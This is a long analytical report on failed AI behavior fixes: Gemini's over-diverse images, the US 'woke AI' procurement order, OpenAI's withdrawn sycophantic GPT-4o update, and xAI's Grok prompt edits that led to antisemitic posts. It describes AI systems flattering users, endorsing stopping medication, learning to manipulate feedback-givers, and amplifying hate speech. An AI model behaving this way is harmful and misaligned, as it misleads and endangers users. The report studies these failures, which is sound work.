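Elon Musk, who called Gemini "woke" and "racist", and other critics blamed Google's politics. The best evidence for this view is that Gemini refused requests for white couples but not for Chinese ones, which a neutral mistake would not obviously cause. Krawczyk said that Google took "representation and bias seriously" and designed its pictures accordingly, so values certainly influenced the choice of what to fix. They may also have influenced the testing, since a team worried about pictures with too few people of color may not think to look for too many. This is speculation, but it would explain how capable engineers missed such a conspicuous fault.

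Critics on the left also disliked this kind of fix, which the political explanation does not easily explain. Offert and Phan, writing about DALL·E 2, called OpenAI's version of anti-racism "primarily self-serving" and argued that it concealed racial injustice instead of confronting it. They thought the motive was to protect a commercial product. Google had a similar interest, since an image generator that draws only one kind of person is worse for most of the world's users.

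The best explanation is that Google had a defensible aim but specified it badly. When a user asks for a picture of someone walking a dog, no default is neutral, including always drawing a white man, so varying the person is reasonable. But Google failed to limit the variation to requests that needed it. This explains the German soldiers well, but it doesn't fully explain the refusals, and Google has never published enough detail to show what caused them.

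The Decoder raised a different but weak defense, that generative AI is not really for historical accuracy. A user who requests a photo of a soldier from a named country and year is asking for historical accuracy, and Raghavan himself wrote that users "should absolutely" get an accurate response in such cases.

John Carmack, a programmer who works on AI, argued that companies should publish the instructions and filters that control how their products behave. Publishing them would not have prevented the error, but it could have shortened the argument about Google's motives, because outsiders could have checked whether the rule mentioned historical context or treated white people differently.

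### The "woke AI" order and federal contracts

Seventeen months after the pause, the episode became a justification for US government policy. On July 23, 2025, President Donald Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order on the AI that federal agencies buy. Its first example is a "major AI model" that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings in pictures. The order does not name the company, but TechRepublic's *Trump Exec Order Mandates No 'Woke' AI in Government* connects its examples to Google's Gemini and Meta's Imagine, another picture generator.

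The order attributes the pictures to a model "trained to prioritize DEI [diversity, equity and inclusion] requirements at the cost of accuracy". The evidence does not fully support this. Google admitted that it had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but described the historical errors as unintended. The users' findings also suggest that instructions were added to the request, which involves no training.

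Under the order, agencies may buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires truthful answers to factual questions and acknowledgment of uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, bars developers from intentionally encoding partisan or ideological judgments in a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order requires the budget office to let vendors meet the second principle by disclosing material such as their system prompts.

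The order defines a language model as one that produces responses in natural language. Its main requirements therefore don't cover a picture generator such as Imagen 2, even though the order's leading example is pictures. They would presumably cover a chatbot that rewrites requests for pictures.

According to FedScoop's *Vetting of ‘ideological bias’ in AI models in new Trump plan*, Ryan Hauser of the Mercatus Center, a research center at George Mason University, called the requirement "an impossible standard". The same article reports that Kit Walsh of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, suspected the aim was to control what information AI tools provide. The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) warns that developers could become hesitant to work on racial inequities at all. That would be another overcorrection,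 because the narrow defaults Google was trying to fix were a real fault.

The White House budget office issued guidance on December 11, 2025. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) requires agencies to put the two principles into new contracts for language models and to update their purchasing policies by March 11, 2026. Agencies must ask vendors for at least an acceptable use policy, a summary document such as a system card, resources for users, and a way to report outputs that violate the principles. They may also ask for system prompts, descriptions of filters, and the results of bias tests. Agencies have to apply the guidance to image generators only "where practicable". The guidance expires after two years unless the budget office extends it.

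Some of these requests could have exposed Gemini's faults. Vought mentions a bias test that uses pairs of prompts on political topics, much as users changed one word in the glamour-shot prompt. If Google had disclosed the rewriting instructions, a careful reader could have noticed the missing condition. But the test and the disclosure are both optional, and a standard system card might have contained neither. The law firm Crowell & Moring points out in *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* that the guidance does not ban any particular model. Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, criticizes the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

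Agencies have since applied the order differently. The Pentagon issued contract templates in a memo dated October 20, 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026). MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* reports that the templates keep both principles and give contractors 15 business days to respond to written notice of an output that appears to violate them.

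The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the government, moved away from the order's language. Its March 2026 draft terms would have barred contractors from intentionally encoding partisan or ideological judgments, according to ExecutiveGov's *GSA Issues Draft AI Contract Terms*. The GSA dropped that ban and most mentions of "unbiased AI principles" after two rounds of public comment. The final clause, mandatory from October 19, 2026, calls for "reasonable efforts" to make a model accurate and objective, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, welcomed the change and called the original requirement unworkable, according to FedScoop's *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*. The government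 can still test models for "unsolicited ideological content", a phrase that Corynne McSherry, the Electronic Frontier Foundation's legal director, found unclear.

The GSA clause also covers changes to a product already in use. A contractor has seven calendar days to tell the government about a material change that materially increases biased output, weakens safeguards, or makes answers less truthful. This could expose a harmful behavior fix quickly, but only if the contractor knows the fix has done harm.

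## The GPT-4o update withdrawn for flattery, April 2025

Google's trouble with Gemini probably came largely from text added to users' requests. In April 2025, OpenAI changed the ChatGPT model itself through new post-training, then withdrew the update within days because it flattered users.

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI had added it to ChatGPT in May 2024 and updated it several times since. The April update combined improvements meant to make better use of user feedback, memory (information from a user's earlier conversations) and fresher data, among other things. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first public explanation, adds that the company had adjusted the default personality to feel "more intuitive and effective" across many tasks.

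The update was broader than a fix such as blocking a label, because no single reported bug prompted it. But OpenAI tested it in a similar way. Each component looked beneficial on its own, and no test before release measured the fault that appeared when OpenAI combined them.

### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. Sam Altman, its chief executive, posted that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality". Over the weekend, users shared examples of ChatGPT's new, excitable manner and complained about it, as Nolan (2025) reported in Fortune.

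VentureBeat (2025) reproduces a ChatGPT exchange posted by an account that often criticizes AI. The prompt was in the voice of someone who had stopped taking medication and left their family, believing the family was sending radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT praised the person's strength and courage and added, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to make ChatGPT less creepy* (2025), a Reddit user who announced a plan to stop taking medication also got a reply that began "I am so proud of you".

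Other replies were merely absurd. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, quoted at length a reply in which ChatGPT called a plan to sell "shit on a stick" as a gag gift "genius" (Willison 2025). The Reddit user who posted the exchange said ChatGPT had also recommended investing $30,000. When another user asked about his IQ in deliberately misspelled, ungrammatical English, ChatGPT estimated it at 130 to 145.

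People wrote at least some of these prompts to provoke a bad answer, and they shared the worst answers they got. The examples show what the model could produce but are weak evidence of how often it did so in ordinary use. OpenAI has not published a rate of such answers for either the withdrawn version or the one before it.

On Sunday, Altman wrote that "the last couple of" GPT-4o updates had made the model's personality "too sycophant-y and annoying". Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt as a quick patch before the slower rollback. On Monday, Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at the company, wrote that OpenAI had "originally launched with a system message that had unintended behavior effects" and had since found an antidote. The old prompt reportedly contained the line "Try to match the user's vibe". Willison believed OpenAI had removed that line as part of the fix, but the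 company had not confirmed this.

The rollback began the same Monday and took about a day. It returned users from the withdrawn version, HH, to a late March version that employees called GG, according to the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). The investigation drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

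The rollback restored GG, which was also too flattering. GG was one of the updates Altman had complained about on Sunday, but OpenAI did not go back further because it wanted to keep GG's gains in math, science and coding. The rollback therefore removed only the latest increase in flattery.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. Most of these cases probably involved versions other than the April update, because it was in general use for only a few days and company leaders had been receiving strange emails from enthralled users since March.

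### How several reward signals become one score

OpenAI has to combine its reward signals into a single number to decide which of two replies is better. It has not published its formula, but the simplest method, a weighted average, is enough to show how the flattery could have arisen.

In an invented example, a user describes a weak business plan and the model can give a candid reply or a flattering one. The main signal, which rewards sound advice, gives the candid reply 0.8 and the flattering one 0.6. A second signal predicts user approval and gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If approval carries a share *w* of the total weight, the combined scores are:

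- Candid: 0.8 × (1 − *w*) + 0.5 × *w* = 0.8 − 0.3*w*
- Flattering: 0.6 × (1 − *w*) + 0.9 × *w* = 0.6 + 0.3*w*

The flattering reply scores higher overall when *w* is more than one third, because the candid reply scores 0.2 higher on the main signal but 0.4 lower on approval, and 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.4) is one third.

Suppose the company starts with 80 points of weight on the main signal and 20 on approval. One team adds a signal from thumbs-up ratings, which adds 15 points to approval. Another team reduces the main signal to 55 points to make room for something that doesn't affect this comparison.

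| Version | Approval's share of the weight | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20% | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| With the thumbs signal | 30% | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| With the smaller main signal | 27% | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| With both changes | 39% | 0.68 | 0.72 |

The candid reply still wins after either change alone, but it loses after both. Changes outside the weights can have the same effect. If better memory made the flattery more personal and raised its approval score from 0.9 to 1.0, the threshold would fall from 33% to about 29%, and the thumbs signal alone would cross it.

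OpenAI said the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that the update's changes had together "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had restrained sycophancy.

A small difference in scores can also produce a large difference in behavior. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyzes an idealized form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In this idealized form, training multiplies the probability of each reply by *e* raised to the power of β times its score, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. The number β sets how strongly training favors high scores.

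Suppose the model gave the two replies equally often before this training, and β is 50. With the original weights, training reduces the flattering reply to about 2% of answers. With both changes, training raises it to 84%, although the two replies' scores then differ by only about 0.03.

The same calculation gives 30% flattering replies with the thumbs signal alone and 12% with the smaller main signal alone. Each change alone is harmless only in the sense that candid replies remain more common. In this example, a company that counted flattering replies would have had a warning about each change before combining them. OpenAI's launch process did not include such a count.

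### The review before launch

OpenAI's engineers had created many candidate versions of GPT-4o, each with a slightly different training recipe. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company narrowed them to the few with the highest scores on intelligence and safety evaluations, then tested those on some of its users. Four employees said that people liked the answers from one version, called HH, better and were more likely to return every day.

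OpenAI said its offline evaluations, especially those of behavior, also "generally looked good". But none of its deployment evaluations tracked sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, with some coverage of high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI also measured hallucination (the invention of false information) and deception, but mainly to monitor progress. Its ongoing research on emotional reliance and on models that mirror their users was not yet part of the launch process.

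The lack of a sycophancy test is hard to excuse. OpenAI's own published rules for model behavior discouraged sycophancy, and its competitor Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022, as Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out.

The A/B test could not reliably detect flattery, because it measured much the same thing as the new reward signal. OpenAI relied partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings both to train the model and to check it. If flattery raises those ratings, a model that has learned to flatter will do well in both training and testing. Picking the version users liked best from several candidates would also tend to select a flattering one, even if the candidates' flattery differed only by chance.

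Before a launch, experienced OpenAI staff spend time talking to the model in what the company calls "vibe checks". OpenAI acknowledged that some of these testers had said the updated model "felt" slightly off. By its account, no tester explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style.

Employees gave Hill and Valentino-DeVries an account less favorable to OpenAI. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said the team had found HH off because it was too eager to prolong conversations and to validate the user in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. Both accounts could be literally true, since a discussion on Slack need not appear as a flag in a formal review. But if the employees are right, OpenAI had more than a vague unease to act on.

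OpenAI launched anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called that decision "the wrong call". It was somewhat defensible at the time, because a company that ships frequent updates can't cancel one whenever a tester dislikes the model's manner, and the measurements were all positive. But none of them could have revealed the flattery. Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over the vibe checks. That seems right, although the testers' judgment would have been easier to defend if someone had measured the problem, for example by counting how often HH praised a bad plan.

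### What OpenAI promised to change

In its two posts, OpenAI made a long list of commitments. It said that it would:

- treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as grounds to block a launch, even if the evidence is qualitative and the A/B results look good
- add sycophancy evaluations to the deployment process, and improve its other offline evaluations and A/B tests
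- give hands-on testing more weight in the final decision
- sometimes let volunteers try an "alpha" version before launch
- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations
- give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction when it uses their feedback
- let users choose from several default personalities and give feedback that affects their conversations immediately.

The first commitment, to allow qualitative evidence to stop a launch, matters most because it could help with faults that nobody has thought to measure, while a new test helps only with the fault it measures. It is also the hardest commitment to check from outside, because OpenAI did not specify how much concern would be enough to stop a launch.

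The conflict between different kinds of evidence recurred with the August 2026 version of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI again favored online results over a warning, which came from simulated conversations about self-harm, but this time it disclosed the discrepancy.

OpenAI proposed a choice of personalities for a different reason. It argued that a single default could not suit the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week. That is true of tone, but it does little to address the reply about stopping medication, which would have been wrong in any tone. The company introduced selectable personalities, one of which later caused another fault. In August 2025 it replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which was less flattering.

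### Why users' ratings can reward flattery

OpenAI's explanation depends on the claim that people sometimes give higher ratings to replies that are worse for them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested this claim in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Science, March 2026). They examined 11 language models and ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States.

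The researchers first measured how often models approve of what a user has done or plans to do. They used 3,027 general requests for advice, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and 6,560 statements describing potentially harmful actions. Another language model classified the responses, and the researchers calculated the share that explicitly approved of the action, leaving out responses that took no clear position.

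People approved 39% of the time on the general requests. Cheng and colleagues write in one place that the models approved 48% more often, and in another that they approved 49% more often. Their chart labels each model with its difference from the human figure, so both numbers appear to be percentage points, which would put the models' average near 87%. That average leaves out responses that took no clear position, which matters because the typical model took a clear position in only 885 responses to these requests.

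The models approved of the user's conduct in 51% of the Reddit cases and 47% of the harmful ones. The human rate for the Reddit cases was 0% because the researchers had chosen only posts in which the forum blamed the writer. Results were similar when the researchers used crowdworkers' judgments instead.

#### The experiments with people

In two of the experiments, 1,605 participants imagined being in one of four conflicts taken from the Reddit posts. In each conflict, the forum had blamed the writer and GPT-4o had sided with the writer. Participants read a reply that approved or disapproved of their conduct, then rated how right they felt and how willing they were to repair the relationship. In the third, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a conflict from their own lives with an approving or disapproving chatbot.

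| Change after approving replies, compared with disapproving ones | Imagined conflicts (two experiments) | Real conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +62% and +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% and −21% | −10% |

The effects were smaller but still clear when people discussed real conflicts, which is the more realistic test. Participants nevertheless rated the approving replies about 9% to 15% higher in quality. They also trusted the approving chatbot more, and their ratings of how likely they were to use it again were 13% higher. These measures are close to those OpenAI looked at in April 2025, when users preferred HH and came back to it more often.

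The researchers also compared warm, humanlike wording with neutral, machinelike wording. Tone made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. Offering a cooler personality therefore does not necessarily remove the harmful part of sycophancy, which lies in what the reply approves of.

The experiments compared approving replies only with disapproving ones, leaving out neutral replies because people often took them as approval. The results therefore show that people prefer hearing they were right to hearing they were wrong, but not that they enjoy being called geniuses, and many ChatGPT users plainly did not. Each participant also had only one session. People may like a compliment the first time but find it annoying by the twentieth, which would help explain how HH could do well in a test and annoy people within a weekend. OpenAI said much the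 same when it admitted to focusing too much on short-term feedback.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, asked after the rollback what a sycophancy test would have shown if the company had run one. The answer depends on what the test measured. Cheng and colleagues observe that earlier tests mostly measured agreement with explicit claims, such as that Nice is the capital of France. A model could correct such mistakes every time and still congratulate someone on leaving their family. To catch the replies that caused the outcry, OpenAI would have needed to test whether the model approved of bad decisions.

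The 11 models included some from OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. None of the companies commented directly on the study, according to Fortune (2026).

### Outside tests of OpenAI's explanation

The update almost certainly made ChatGPT more sycophantic. Complaints followed immediately, and OpenAI confirmed the change, though doing so was against its own interest. It is much less certain which part of the update was responsible. In its post of May 2, 2025, OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment" and said only that each of the changes "may have played a part". The employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries were more definite, saying that teams examining HH had found the cause to be too much weight in training on exchanges that users had liked.

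Nobody outside OpenAI appears to have tested either version directly. A proper test would train models with different parts of the training recipe removed. Covering every combination of just the three changes OpenAI named would take eight models. Only OpenAI has the data and reward signals to train them, and it has not published such a comparison.

Outside researchers have tested separate parts of the explanation on other models and data. One part is that human ratings favor agreement. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) analyzed human comparisons of replies that Anthropic had collected. Whether a reply matched the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the best predictors of which one people preferred. The effect was modest, since no single feature made a difference of more than about six percentage points to the chance that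 a reply was preferred. The preference model trained on such comparisons also rewarded truthfulness.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, found a weaker and less uniform pattern. The researchers scored how agreeable the replies were in three collections of human comparisons. People preferred the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points in the three collections. Much of this preference was for replies that agreed with users who were right, as a good assistant should.

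One of the Meta study's collections comes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare replies from different models and vote. When the user had made an invalid claim about a moral or personal matter, Arena voters favored the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points. In a collection from paid annotators in five countries, the difference was −2.3 points. ChatGPT's thumbs ratings are probably closer to the Arena votes, since they also come from ordinary users judging answers as they please. If so, the study supports OpenAI's suspicion of those ratings but undermines the broader claim that human feedback always teaches flattery.

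Training then amplifies the preference. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), which appeared five months before the GPT-4o update, describes the experiment closest to OpenAI's situation. Researchers repeatedly trained a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it learned to manipulate the simulated users. They blamed the imperfect feedback and expected other training methods to produce the same result.

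Shapira and colleagues tested amplification with publicly available reward models, programs trained to predict human preferences. They took factual questions to which a user had suggested a wrong answer, and for each one generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing replies got the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. The researchers then had a model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. Generating more candidates made the chosen reply more sycophantic on the questions where agreeing replies had earned the higher average reward, and more truthful on the rest.

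That result supports the mechanism but shows its limits. Correction earned the higher reward on most questions, so optimizing for human preferences does not always push toward flattery. The questions were also factual, unlike most of the exchanges that embarrassed OpenAI.

Memory is the other possible cause for which there is outside evidence. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models by placing a short profile of the user before a message designed to invite undue agreement. The profile increased undue agreement in all of them, by seven percentage points on average and by 21 points for GPT-4o Mini, a smaller relative of the model in ChatGPT. The increase was smaller when a long conversation separated the profile from the message. The users were synthetic and the profiles more prominent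 than remembered details might be in ChatGPT, so the figures cannot be applied directly to ChatGPT. The results still make it plausible that OpenAI's improvements to memory contributed to the update's sycophancy.

Two facts from April cast doubt on the thumbs signal as the only cause. Altman considered the March version too sycophantic as well, although OpenAI says the April update introduced that signal. McLaughlin blamed the system prompt, which OpenAI's posts mention only as part of the remedy. The prompt and the training may both have contributed. The rollback can't separate their effects, because OpenAI had already changed the prompt the night before.

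Observers also disagree about whether this was a mistake or bound to happen. Emmett Shear, who was briefly OpenAI's chief executive in 2023, called such behavior "the inevitable result" of shaping a model's personality with A/B tests, according to VentureBeat. Cheng and colleagues argue more cautiously that developers have little commercial reason to reduce sycophancy, since users prefer sycophantic models and return to them. The researchers want regulators to consider requiring audits before release.

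The incentive to flatter users is real, but it does not make flattery inevitable. In the Meta study, 14 models given the same messages and no user profile showed undue agreement at rates from 0.18% to 47.88%, with some of Anthropic's Claude models near the bottom of that range. All 14 came from companies that want people to use their models, so much of the difference must come from how each company trained and tested them.

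## Grok's changed instructions and extremist posts, 2025

In 2025, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, repeatedly edited the system prompt of its chatbot, Grok, to change how it discussed politics and Musk himself. New failures followed several of these edits. In the worst, on July 8, Grok publicly praised Adolf Hitler.

The extremist posts appeared on X, Musk's social network, where anyone can tag @grok in a post and get a public reply. People can also use Grok privately in an app, where it runs with different instructions. *Asking Grok* (2026), a study of how people use the public version, found that they mostly ask about something already posted in a conversation. Fact-checking and requests for context made up 54.4% of the prompts. Grok needs the surrounding posts to answer such requests, so text written by other users influences its replies.

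### Unauthorized edits in February and May

In February 2025, X users asked Grok who spread the most misinformation and then asked to see its "thought process". Grok replied that it had an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation" (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). Igor Babuschkin, an xAI engineer, confirmed the change. He said that an employee had made it because "they thought it would help", that Musk was not involved, and that xAI reversed it as soon as users pointed it out.

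Babuschkin did not say what the employee was trying to help with. The most likely problem was Grok's unflattering answers about Musk, since it had at some point called him "the top misinformation spreader on X", according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025).

An edit early on May 14 caused Grok to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim for which there is no evidence, in replies to unrelated posts. One user asked about a baseball pitcher's pay and got an answer about attacks on white farmers. DiResta's *We're all trying to find the guy who did this* describes another user who posted a video of a kitten playing with water and got a reply on the same subject.

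Before xAI gave an explanation, Matthew Guzdial, an AI researcher at the University of Alberta, suspected that Grok's system prompt was the cause of its posts. He told 404 Media in *Why Did Grok Start Talking About White Genocide?* that training a model to spread one person's ideology quickly is difficult, but editing its instructions is easy. xAI then confirmed that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company restored the earlier prompt, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025).

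The evidence for the cause is therefore good, although xAI did not explain the employee's motive. The mechanism resembles that of Gemini's diversity rule. An instruction about one political topic can affect the answer to a question about baseball unless the instruction is clearly limited to that topic.

xAI responded with two remedies. It began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and it promised measures to stop employees from changing the prompt without review. Both were aimed at a lone employee making a secret edit. In July, the company made a politically charged edit openly, and it says that other instructions entered through code.

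### Musk's complaints and the July instructions

The July changes followed a series of complaints from Musk. In June, Grok had answered that right-wing political violence since 2016 had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence. Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it. NPR notes that the answer was true, so in at least this instance xAI set out to correct an accurate answer that Musk disliked.

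Musk also planned to retrain Grok, and on June 21 he asked X users for "divisive facts" that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true". Czopek found that the replies included claims that secondhand smoke is not real and that COVID-19 vaccines killed millions of people. It is not known whether xAI trained the July version of Grok on any of these replies.

On Friday, July 4, Musk announced that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly". Over the weekend, the company added two instructions to Grok's published system prompt. The first was to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased". The second was to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided they were well substantiated. It was unclear what evidence would count as substantiation if Grok also had to presume that media sources were biased.

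NPR and the New York Times date the change to Grok's prompt to Sunday, July 6, but *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that Lucas Hansen, cofounder of the AI nonprofit CivAI, dated it to Monday. According to eWeek, xAI updated the prompt several times between Sunday and Tuesday, so both dates could be right.

Grok's answers soon changed. When asked whether electing more Democrats would be bad, it said this would be "detrimental" and cited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research group. *'Improved' Grok criticizes Democrats and Hollywood's 'Jewish executives'* (Ha, 2025) reports that by Sunday Grok had also told a user that "Jewish executives" dominated the major film studios and that critics connected this with progressive content. This was a regression from June, when Grok had described claims of "Jewish control" as antisemitic, according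 to eWeek.

### The posts of July 8 and xAI's apology

On July 8, an X account named "Cindy Steinberg", apparently a troll account, caused outrage by celebrating the deaths of children in floods in Texas. When users tagged Grok, it misidentified an unrelated woman in a screenshot as Steinberg and added, "and that surname? Every damn time", a phrase from an antisemitic meme. When asked which historical figure could best deal with the problem, it named Hitler. In other threads, it called itself "MechaHitler", after a video game character, and wrote violent rape narratives at users' request.

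xAI removed the "politically incorrect" instruction that day and disabled Grok on X at 3:13 PM Pacific time. By then Grok had also insulted Turkey's president, and Turkey blocked some access to it.

Overnight on July 11–12, xAI apologized for "horrific behavior" and published a technical explanation, which the Dutch-language page *Groks instructies* reproduces. The company blamed an update to "a code path upstream of the @grok bot", not the published instruction. It said the update had accidentally added old instructions, no longer meant for use, to the ones Grok was already receiving.

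News reports often ran the published line and the old instructions together, but they differ in most respects:

| | Published line | Old instructions |
|---|---|---|
| What it asked for | Not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims that are well substantiated | To be "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", reflect a post's tone, and reply "just like a human" |
| When it applied | From about July 6 until July 8 | From about 11 PM on July 7 until 3:13 PM on July 8, Pacific time |
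| How it got there | xAI edited the system prompt deliberately | A code update added them by accident, according to xAI |
| How the public learned of it | xAI posted it on GitHub | xAI disclosed it in the apology |

Some evidence supports xAI's claim that the instructions were old. They included an order not to "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media", and Quiroz-Gutierrez had reported on July 8, before the apology, that the prompt xAI introduced in May contained a similar warning. This similarity makes it plausible that the code revived earlier text, but it doesn't show whether that was an accident.

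#### What xAI says it tested

xAI said that it evaluates changes to @grok before release. It described the process for a new model in detail. First it tests the model by itself, then it connects the model to @grok and tests the two together, including the special system prompt and the range of personalities found on X. That would be a system-level review. But the update of July 7 changed the code around the model and not the model itself, and xAI did not say which of these tests, if any, it ran on that update.

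After the posts appeared, xAI ran ablations on the instructions and named three as the "main culprits":

- the instruction to tell it like it is and not fear offending people who are politically correct
- the instruction to understand a post's "tone, context and language" and reflect them
- the instruction to reply like a human, be engaging, and not repeat information already in the post.

According to xAI, these lines sometimes made Grok put an engaging answer ahead of its "core values". They also made it reinforce whatever leanings a thread already had, including hate speech.

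Few companies publish an ablation after a public failure, and this one makes xAI's account much more useful than Google's explanation of Gemini. But xAI gave no numbers, so readers cannot tell whether removing the three lines reduced extremist replies in the test threads from 50% to zero or from 5% to 2%.

### How tone-matching can make a hostile thread worse

A language model writes a reply by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text from everything in its input. For a public Grok reply, the input includes xAI's instructions, the thread and the user's question. The model doesn't firmly separate instructions from other text, so posts in the thread influence the reply even without an instruction to imitate them. An instruction to reflect their tone strengthens that influence.

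Take an invented thread in which someone posts an inflammatory message, four people answer with insults about the author's ethnicity, and a fifth tags Grok and asks, "Thoughts?" A cautious assistant could criticize the original message and ignore the insults. With the old instructions, Grok had reasons to do something else:

1. The request to reflect the tone and context of the post favors a hostile reply.
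2. The request not to repeat information rules out a bland summary, so Grok has to add something new. In a thread about a person's ethnicity, that may be a further generalization about the ethnic group.
3. The line about offending people weakens the model's usual tendency to decline or soften such a remark.
4. Grok's reply then becomes part of the thread. When the next user tags it, the model receives its own insult as an example of how it talks here.

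The last step could explain why some conversations got worse as they went on. In *No, Grok, No*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes a similar loop, in which a model that has produced extreme statements then predicts what else the source of such statements would produce.

None of the three lines looks dangerous alone, and in ordinary threads they probably made Grok more pleasant to use. If a user jokes about a football result, a joking answer is welcome. *Asking Grok* classified only 0.4% of prompts as related to harassment, so a random sample of 500 would contain about two. Hostile threads may be more common than that, because a polite question can follow an ugly argument. But a test drawn from typical traffic could still easily have missed the problem, so xAI needed to seek out hostile threads.

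### Objections to xAI's explanation

Musk gave a simpler version of the company's account on July 9, when he wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too eager to please. The historian Angus Johnston called both explanations "easily falsified", according to TechCrunch's *xAI and Grok apologize for 'horrific behavior'* (2025). He pointed to a widely shared example that Grok had "initiated" with "no previous bigoted posting in the thread" and had continued despite objections from several users.

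Other reporting supports him. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) also describes some of the Nazi references as unprompted. CBS News reported that Grok acknowledged several times that it had misidentified "Cindy Steinberg" and then went on making antisemitic comments, sometimes in the same conversation. If Grok had only been copying the users it was replying to, their objections should have made its posts less extreme.

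This is a serious problem for Musk's version but less of one for the ablation, because an instruction to be engaging and unafraid of offending people can produce a bigoted remark in a thread that contains none. Grok may also have been drawing on posts from outside the thread. Newser's *Musk's Chatbot Begins Calling Itself 'MechaHitler'*, citing Rolling Stone, says that Grok had apparently absorbed a large amount of antisemitic abuse aimed at the Steinberg account. Mowshowitz adds that users can hide instructions in messages to Grok, so a screenshot doesn't necessarily show everything the model received. This could be true of Johnston's example too, though nobody has shown that hidden instructions explain it.

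The old instructions cannot have caused Grok's remarks about Jewish executives, which had already made the news on Sunday, July 6, because the instructions did not go live until late on Monday. Those remarks were milder than the praise of Hitler, and the user had asked leading questions, but they were the same kind of antisemitic claim. xAI's statement dealt only with July 8 and did not mention the published line.

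According to Wyatt Walls, an X user quoted by Mowshowitz, xAI left out another change. Two days before the worst posts, he said, the company had removed prompt lines urging caution with X posts and web search results. If so, xAI deliberately weakened a protection against bad sources shortly before the old instructions, by its account accidentally, increased those sources' influence. The two changes together would have been more dangerous than either alone.

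#### Whether instructions alone could do this

Before xAI disclosed the old instructions, Mowshowitz was "very confident" that adding the published line to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini would not have caused anything similar. He presumed xAI had also changed the model through further training. In *Will the real MechaHitler please stand up?*, Read likewise thought that a badly worded prompt and new training data had probably both contributed.

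Musk's comments give this view some support. On July 12 he wrote that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem by changing the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", according to Maginative (2025). The foundation model is the trained model that receives the system prompt's instructions. xAI, by contrast, had called the root cause "independent of the underlying language model".

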